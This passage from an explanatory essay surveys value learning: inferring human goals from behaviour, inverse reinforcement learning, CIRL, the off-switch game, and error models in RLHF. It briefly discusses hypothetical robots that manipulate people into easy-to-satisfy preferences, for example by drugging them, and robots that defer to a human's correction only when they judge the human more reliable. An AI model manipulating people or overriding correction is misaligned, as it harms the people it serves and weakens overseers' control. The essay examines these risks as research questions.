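Yet this version was the best at prediction. Shah and colleagues moved the walls of the grids and asked each method to predict what the demonstrator would do next. For the optimal demonstrator, the jointly trained version without the near-optimal start was right 72.4% of the time, while no other method exceeded 64%. An exact planner was right only 25.7% of the time but recovered 98.1% of the reward. Several moves are often equally good, so accuracy partly depends on guessing which of them the demonstrator will pick. Even so, selecting the method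 that predicted best would have meant selecting one of the worst at inferring the goal, as one would expect from Christiano's argument.

Using a neural network that only approximates planning also loses some reward compared with the exact planner. For the same optimal demonstrator, the two main learning methods recovered about 87% and 86% of the reward. Shah and colleagues concluded that this loss outweighed the benefit of learning the bias. Better networks might reduce the loss. But the exact planner's assumptions suited a demonstrator without noise, and it averaged only 71.9% across all twelve demonstrators.

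The experiment shows that modest assumptions can be enough in a small world where they are roughly true. The assumption that a person has the same biases in every task is strong, as Shah and colleagues acknowledge, because people probably use different shortcuts in different areas of life. The assumption that someone's goal is known in some tasks is also normative, and it has to come from somewhere other than their behaviour.

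### Models that predict human choices

Prediction has improved a great deal since 2019. *A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition* (Binz, Akata and colleagues, *Nature*, 2025) introduced Centaur, which was trained on data from 90% of the participants in a collection of experiments and tested on the rest. Centaur typically assigned a probability of about 64% to the choices people actually made, compared with 57% for psychologists' specialised models. It also did better than a specialised model when the researchers replaced the spaceships in a familiar task with magic carpets.

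Critics have mostly questioned how Centaur makes its predictions. In *Can Centaur truly simulate human cognition?*, Liu and Ding (2025) removed the task instructions from four experiments, or replaced them with a command to always output the letter J. Centaur still predicted people's choices better than the specialised models in all four, but its accuracy fell, so it was making some use of the instructions. The University of Bristol's *Professor Jeffery Bowers Calls New AI Model of Human Mind 'Absurd'* reports that Bowers and colleagues found that Centaur's short-term memory and reaction times differed considerably from people's.

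*Small Foundation Models of Human Cognition and Behaviour* partially defends such models. When the researchers hid the content of what participants saw and the feedback they received, their own models lost about three quarters of what they had learned and fell below chance, so the models were not relying only on patterns in earlier choices. Models with about a hundredth of Centaur's parameters could match it on new participants, but size still helped on new experiments. Only three of the fourteen trained models beat the best model with no training on human choices on those experiments.

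None of these tests separates goals from errors, because they measure only how closely a model matches human behaviour. *Not Even Wrong* argues that a model like Centaur could learn almost any regular pattern, even one that no serious theory of the mind allows, such as memories that become easier to recall over time. The planner in Armstrong and Mindermann's first theorem is flexible in the same way, so it can fit any goal.

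The experiments contain some information about goals. In one, participants are instructed to choose the slot machines that will give them the most points. A researcher could count every choice that sacrifices points as an error and learn a planner from those cases, much as Shah and colleagues did with known rewards. This would work only as far as participants adopted the stated goal, and some may have wanted mainly to finish quickly. It also couldn't be applied to behaviour outside the laboratory, where people have no instructions that state their goals.

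Behaviour can also leave a person's beliefs undetermined. *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (2025) studies what observers can conclude when several models of the world fit an agent's past actions. These models may imply different actions in new circumstances, so an observer who can predict the agent on familiar tasks may not be able to do so there.

### Looking inside the brain

Another proposal is to examine the brain as well as behaviour. Armstrong and Mindermann illustrate its appeal with a poker game. Alice has a strong hand, but Bob's confident play suggests he may hold the only cards that beat it. She calls his bet, which is consistent with two opposite goals. If she wants money, she may have called because her cards will probably win. If she wants to flatter Bob by losing to him, she may have called because his confidence suggests that he will win.

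Suppose we could read the program that Alice runs. It might estimate her chance of winning from the cards and call if that chance is above a half, or estimate it from Bob's behaviour and call if it is below a half. Knowing which program she runs would reveal what she wants, even though her action does not.

This works only if the variables in the program mean what their names suggest. A brain has no variable names, so a neuroscientist would first have to decide which activity represents money, winning or Bob. Armstrong and Mindermann identify this as the symbol grounding problem, the question of what connects an internal symbol to what it stands for. Solving it for human goals would require more normative assumptions.

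Brain data could still be useful. A wish that someone conceals and never acts on would be missing from their policy but might leave traces in their brain. Evidence that a brain compares several options before choosing would also count against the indifferent planner, although calling the activity a comparison is already an interpretation. But preferences may be a description that observers apply to the whole person, with no corresponding part in the brain. In that case, observers with a complete map of the brain would still have to decide which description to use.

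## Using people's judgements instead of inferring goals from behaviour

Shah's recap, *Future directions for ambitious value learning* (2018), uses Christiano's essay as one step in a longer argument against ambitious value learning. The argument begins with economic incentives, since companies will probably turn to unsafe methods that outperform people if safe ones can't. A safe method therefore has to exceed human performance, which requires separating people's mistakes from their goals. Armstrong and Mindermann proved that a method can't infer both from behaviour alone, and people are so complicated that any specific model of their errors would be partly wrong.

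Shah also argued that keeping the machine uncertain about people's goals does not help. Suppose it has learned everything it can about the smoker and still assigns a 70% probability that he values smoking and 30% that he is addicted. If being wrong would be equally bad either way, supplying cigarettes has the higher expected value, so the machine supplies them, just as it would if it were sure he valued smoking.

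Armstrong reached similar conclusions independently. When he criticised IRL in *(C)IRL is not solely a learning process* (2016), a commenter pointed him to Christiano's essay, and he replied that knowing about it would have saved him from rediscovering the same ideas.

### Researchers who still pursue the full goal

Shah thought ambitious value learning might still work, because some methods could miss a person's true values and still find a good enough goal. A designer could add the assumption that regret is bad, or that what people say about their values should mostly agree with what they do. A designer could also optimise less by using a "quantiliser", which ranks possible actions by the inferred goal and picks at random from the top few per cent. If an action ranks first out of the top 100 only because the inferred goal is wrong, a maximiser will always take it, but a quantiliser choosing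 among those 100 will take it 1% of the time.

Wei Dai suggested another approach in the comments on *What is ambitious value learning?*. The machine would first ask people how they want to live while they work out their values, and then learn their values only from lives lived that way. Shah replied that this is an error model too, in which people may be wrong about anything except how they want their lives to go. For example, people might say they want freedom from manipulation when they would be better off hearing the machine's arguments about what they care about. Dai agreed that he was almost certainly mistaken about how he wanted his own life to go. Shah still thought the result might be close enough to the truth to produce a great future.

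Charlie Steiner, another alignment researcher, wants to model people as they would wish to be modelled. In *New year, new research agenda post* (2022) he sketches a procedure for a machine with unlimited computing power:

1. Generate a huge variety of models that predict the world and include some claim about what the person values.
2. Score each model by rules that reward accuracy, simplicity and agreement with some labelled examples.
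3. Combine the highly rated models to evaluate plans.
4. Look among the inferred preferences for any about the modelling itself, adjust the scoring rules slightly to respect them, and repeat.

Steiner gives the example of a smoker. The models that predict his behaviour well may represent him as wanting cigarettes. But if he would like others to treat the craving as an addiction, the next round gives more weight to models that treat it that way, without anyone having to decide in advance that smoking is a mistake.

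Someone still has to choose the starting rules, and one of Steiner's open problems is which preferences to treat as biases. A smoker in denial, like the man Steinhardt and Evans describe, would ask to be modelled as someone who enjoys smoking. The procedure could then confirm his mistake, unless the rules gave more weight to something else he cares about, such as his health. Steiner wrote that nobody could yet design a satisfactory value learner, even with infinite computing power. Christiano had written much the same seven years earlier.

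### Settling for smaller goals

Christiano distinguished two aims in *Ambitious vs. narrow value learning*. An ambitious system learns someone's preferences about the very long term well enough that it could keep pursuing them after the person's death. A narrow system learns the subgoals and instrumental values behind what the person is doing now, such as scheduling an appointment. In *What is narrow value learning?* (2019), Shah uses the term slightly differently, for any method that produces the behaviour people want in a limited domain but isn't expected to handle new circumstances. He counts most existing work on IRL as narrow. Someone who had worked on IRL made a similar point to Dai in the comments on Armstrong's post, so the case against ambitious value learning mostly does not apply to what IRL researchers were trying to do.

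A narrow system can still outperform the person it helps, because people can often judge results they could not have produced. Ana, the chess novice, would recognise the loss of her queen as a mistake once someone pointed it out. A machine that had learned only that she wants to keep her queen could warn her about the distant bishop and would not interfere with her pawn sacrifice.

This approach assumes that people's subgoals are mostly worth pursuing and that people can recognise their mistakes when they see them. If someone decides to see the wrong kind of specialist, an AI using this approach will efficiently help them book the appointment. When people run a company or set policy, their most serious mistake may be their choice of subgoals.

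Dai worried that this gap would widen. He predicted, in the discussion of Armstrong's post, that AI would speed up well-understood activities such as scientific computation long before it helped people work out their values. Christiano replied that this was a separate problem from controlling AI, and that he expected philosophical errors to do modest harm for some time. If Dai is right, narrow help makes people better at carrying out plans but not at choosing them.

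### Teaching the machine

In standard IRL, the robot only observes the person. *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) instead describes a game, CIRL, in which a human and a robot both take part and receive the same reward. The human knows the reward function at the start, while the robot has only a probability for each candidate reward function. Both see each other's actions, so the human has a reason to teach and the robot to learn.

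The best way to teach a task is often different from the best way to do it. Someone who makes coffee efficiently never shows a robot watching them where the spare beans are. In one of the researchers' simulations, a demonstrator moved around a grid with two areas of high reward. An expert who only maximised reward went to one area and stayed there, so the robot learned where the maximum was but little else. A demonstrator who was trying to teach visited both areas, which improved the robot's estimate of the whole reward function.

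CIRL still needs an error model. The human in the game knows the reward exactly, and the robot has to know how the human's actions depend on it. Steiner observes that CIRL can handle irrational people only if someone writes down a specific model of their irrationality. In Armstrong's example, a robot assumes that people are perfectly rational, so when a person at gunpoint reports being maximally happy, it concludes that the person enjoys being threatened.

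Armstrong feared that such a robot would manipulate people into wanting whatever was easiest to provide. Christiano thought this unlikely in a properly built system, where the person's preferences are fixed before the robot acts and the robot only gathers evidence about them. Another commenter on Armstrong's post gave a numerical example. A robot assigns a 40% probability that a person likes heroin, which would make a dose worth 5, and a 60% probability that they dislike it, which would make it worth −5. The expected value of a dose is 0.4 × 5 − 0.6 × 5 = −1. If the robot believes that the person's answers are equally reliable with or without the drug, it learns nothing more by giving a dose, so it doesn't give one.

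Armstrong replied that a robot that could predict the drug's effects could describe the person as rationally wanting heroin once they had been forced to take it. The two disagreed about which models designers would write. The calculation above protects the person only because the robot starts with a sensible prior and does not foresee that the drug will change the answer.

### Deferring to the person

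A machine could also ask before it acts and accept the answer. *CIRL Corrigibility is Fragile* examines a simple version called the off-switch game. The robot can act, switch itself off, or propose the action and let the human decide. If the human is rational and knows what the action is worth, the robot does at least as well by asking as by choosing either other option.

Suppose an action is worth 10 if it is good and −10 if it is bad, and the robot gives a 60% probability that it is good. Acting without asking the human has an expected value of 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 10 = 2, and switching off is worth 0. A human who never errs allows only good actions, so asking is worth 0.6 × 10 = 6. If the human gives the wrong answer with probability *e*, the value of asking becomes 6 − 10*e*, which is more than 2 only when *e* is below 0.4. For a robot that is 90% sure the action is good, *e* must be below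 0.1. In this example, the robot defers to the human only if it thinks the human is less likely to be wrong than the robot is.

The post suggests asking only about short, simple actions that people can evaluate well. A commenter doubted that this would be safe, because a person asked to approve individual bits sent over an internet connection would not understand the consequences. Constant questions would also make the machine useless, as with a household robot that does nothing unwanted but asks before it picks up each mug. The same commenter thought that human irrationality would do little harm if the robot had an exact model of it, and that the real danger was a wrong model.

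Developers of commercial systems face the same choice. OpenAI's Model Spec, which the company reorganised in October 2026, describes how it wants its models to behave. In it, OpenAI asks its models to serve what people value and treats instructions as ordinarily the clearest signal of that. This is a sensible default, but a model needs some idea of human error to recognise the exceptions.

### The error model inside RLHF

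Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) is a standard way of training language models on people's judgements. People compare pairs of answers, and developers fit a reward function to their choices. They then train the model to produce answers that score well. Horter, Markham and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality*, spell out the error model that this involves:

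P(person prefers A to B) = logistic(β × [*r*(A) − *r*(B)])

Here *r* is the reward of an answer, and the logistic function turns any number into a probability. The formula is Boltzmann rationality for two options. If A's reward is higher by 2 and β = 1, the person chooses A about 88% of the time, and the other 12% counts as random noise. Developers usually use the same β for every comparison.

A single β cannot correct for a mistake that most people make. In the "Linda problem", people read about a woman who once campaigned for social justice, and most judge that she is more likely to be a feminist bank teller than to be a bank teller. This is impossible, since every feminist bank teller is a bank teller. If three people in four make this mistake, the fitted reward is higher for the wrong answer whatever β is, because changing β for every comparison only rescales the rewards.

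Horter and colleagues instead gave each comparison its own β. A language model estimated the probability *D* that the chosen answer reflected a cognitive bias, and they set

β = logistic(*k* × [θ − *D*])

where θ is the level of suspicion at which β falls to a half and *k* controls how sharply it falls. With *k* = 10 and θ = 0.5, a choice with *D* = 0.1 gets a β of 0.98, and one with *D* = 0.9 gets 0.02. The second choice then has almost no influence on the reward. With three biased labels for each correct one, the fitted reward favours the correct answer only if the biased labels get less than a third of the β of the correct one.

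The researchers tested this on CogBias, a set of about 29,000 questions designed to reveal 29 biases. They turned each question into a choice between the least and most biased answers, and simulated people's judgements by marking the biased answer as preferred in a set share of cases. Before this tuning, the language model gave the correct answer 42.4% of the time.

| Biased labels for each correct label | Correct answers, fixed β | Correct answers, adjusted β |
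|---|---|---|
| 1 | 47.9% | 82.7% |
| 3 | 1.8% | 67.6% |
| 5 | 1.8% | 53.5% |

With three biased labels for every unbiased one, ordinary RLHF almost eliminated correct answers, while the adjusted version did much better than the untuned model. Other fixed values of β, and random ones, did about as badly as the standard value. On a second dataset with only 21 test questions, the adjusted model's gain over the untuned one was not statistically significant.

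The method worked only where the judging model could recognise the bias. For 21 types of bias, the judging model picked out the more biased answer over 85% of the time, and the method improved on ordinary RLHF by more than 80 percentage points for each type. For four other types, the judging model's accuracy was below 55%, close to guessing, and the method improved results by at most one point.

For each type of bias, Horter and colleagues also used 20 labelled examples to check whether the judge was systematically choosing the wrong answer, and reversed its verdicts if it was. The labels were based on psychologists' standards of correct reasoning, such as the rule that a combination of two things cannot be more probable than one of them alone. These standards supply the normative assumption that behaviour cannot provide. Few people who understand the Linda problem would dispute the rule,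 but the smoker's case has no equivalent standard.

Horter and colleagues acknowledge that letting a language model decide what is true despite people's explicit feedback risks paternalism. They answer that they reinterpret choices only where long-running experiments have shown that people choose less rationally. This defence is reasonable for errors in judging probability, but weaker for biases that resemble tastes, where a psychologist may overrule something the person cares about.

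### Asking a language model what counts as a mistake

Language models may be able to supply such premises for many situations that psychologists haven't studied in the laboratory. People often write about regret, bad habits and foolish decisions, so a model's training data contains many judgements about what counts as a mistake. This is probably the best current reply to Christiano. It is consistent with Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem, because the model learns the extra assumptions from people's judgements rather than from their choices.

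Matthew Barnett made an early case of this kind in *Evaluating the historical value misspecification argument* (2023), addressed to researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), who had long argued that specifying human values would be hard. Eliezer Yudkowsky of MIRI had imagined a device that grants a person's wish for their mother to be further from a burning building by throwing her out of it. Barnett pointed out that GPT-4, then OpenAI's leading model, usually did what people meant and gave reasonable answers to ethical questions. He expected that people could soon ask such a model whether an outcome was good and use its answers as a "human value function" about as reliable as an ordinary person's judgement.

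Barnett claimed only that developers were close to having an adequate function to build into a machine. He left open how to make a machine pursue it. He did not argue that GPT-4 cared about human values, and a model may give good answers about right and wrong and still pursue something else.

Critics answered that ordinary human judgement was too low a standard. Some used "human values" to mean what people would want after much more thought, and working that out might require new moral ideas that no present model or person has. Others accepted that GPT-4 could correctly identify when to call an ambulance, but said the hard part was finding concepts that still lead to good results when a powerful machine optimises for them. Barnett considered this standard unreasonable and inconsistent with MIRI's earlier examples, which depended on common sense.

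Barnett makes the stronger argument about common sense. But Christiano's task was different, because he wanted a machine to do better than the available experts. Steiner had already objected that a model that imitates human writing about values does not separate those values from the other outputs of human thinking. For example, it might not endorse the steps that lead to a cure for cancer, because people wouldn't know to endorse them.

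Later experiments partly support both sides. *Large Language Models Assume People are More Rational than We Really are* (Liu, Geng and colleagues, 2024) compared several models' predictions with a large dataset of human decisions and found that the models predicted more rational choices than people actually made. But when the models inferred people's preferences from their choices, the inferences closely matched those of human observers, who also tend to assume that others act rationally. Such a model has learned how people interpret each other, including their tendency to mistake errors for preferences.

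Shapira, Tennenholtz and Reichart (2026), in *Alignment Makes Language Models Normative, Not Descriptive*, studied how training on human approval affects a model's ability to predict people's decisions. They compared 120 pairs of models, each with a base model, trained only to predict text, and a version tuned with methods such as RLHF. They measured the probabilities both models assigned to 10,050 decisions people had made in games of bargaining, persuasion, negotiation and repeated cooperation. The base model predicted people better in 213 of 235 valid comparisons. Telling the models to predict what a human would do did not eliminate the difference. The tuned models did better on one-off games and simple lotteries, where people's choices are closer to textbook rationality.

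Shapira and colleagues conclude that tuning moves a model from what people do towards what people endorse. If so, developers already have rough models of both, and the difference between them might serve as a first model of human error, though an unreliable one. For example, people in a repeated game retaliate against partners who cheat them, and a tuned model may underestimate this because human raters prefer cooperative answers. The difference would then count retaliation as an error, even though it may be what the player wants and a good strategy.

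The kind of mistake also matters. Bini, Cong and colleagues (2026) gave language models many experiments originally designed to reveal human biases in economic and financial decisions. Large advanced models often gave rational answers in tasks about beliefs, but in tasks about preferences, models answered more like people as they became larger or more advanced. Instructing a model to decide rationally reduced its biases, though this helps only where "rational" has an agreed meaning. Language models therefore seem most useful for judging factual and statistical errors, because researchers can check those verdicts against a correct answer. They can check a verdict on the smoker only against other people's opinions.
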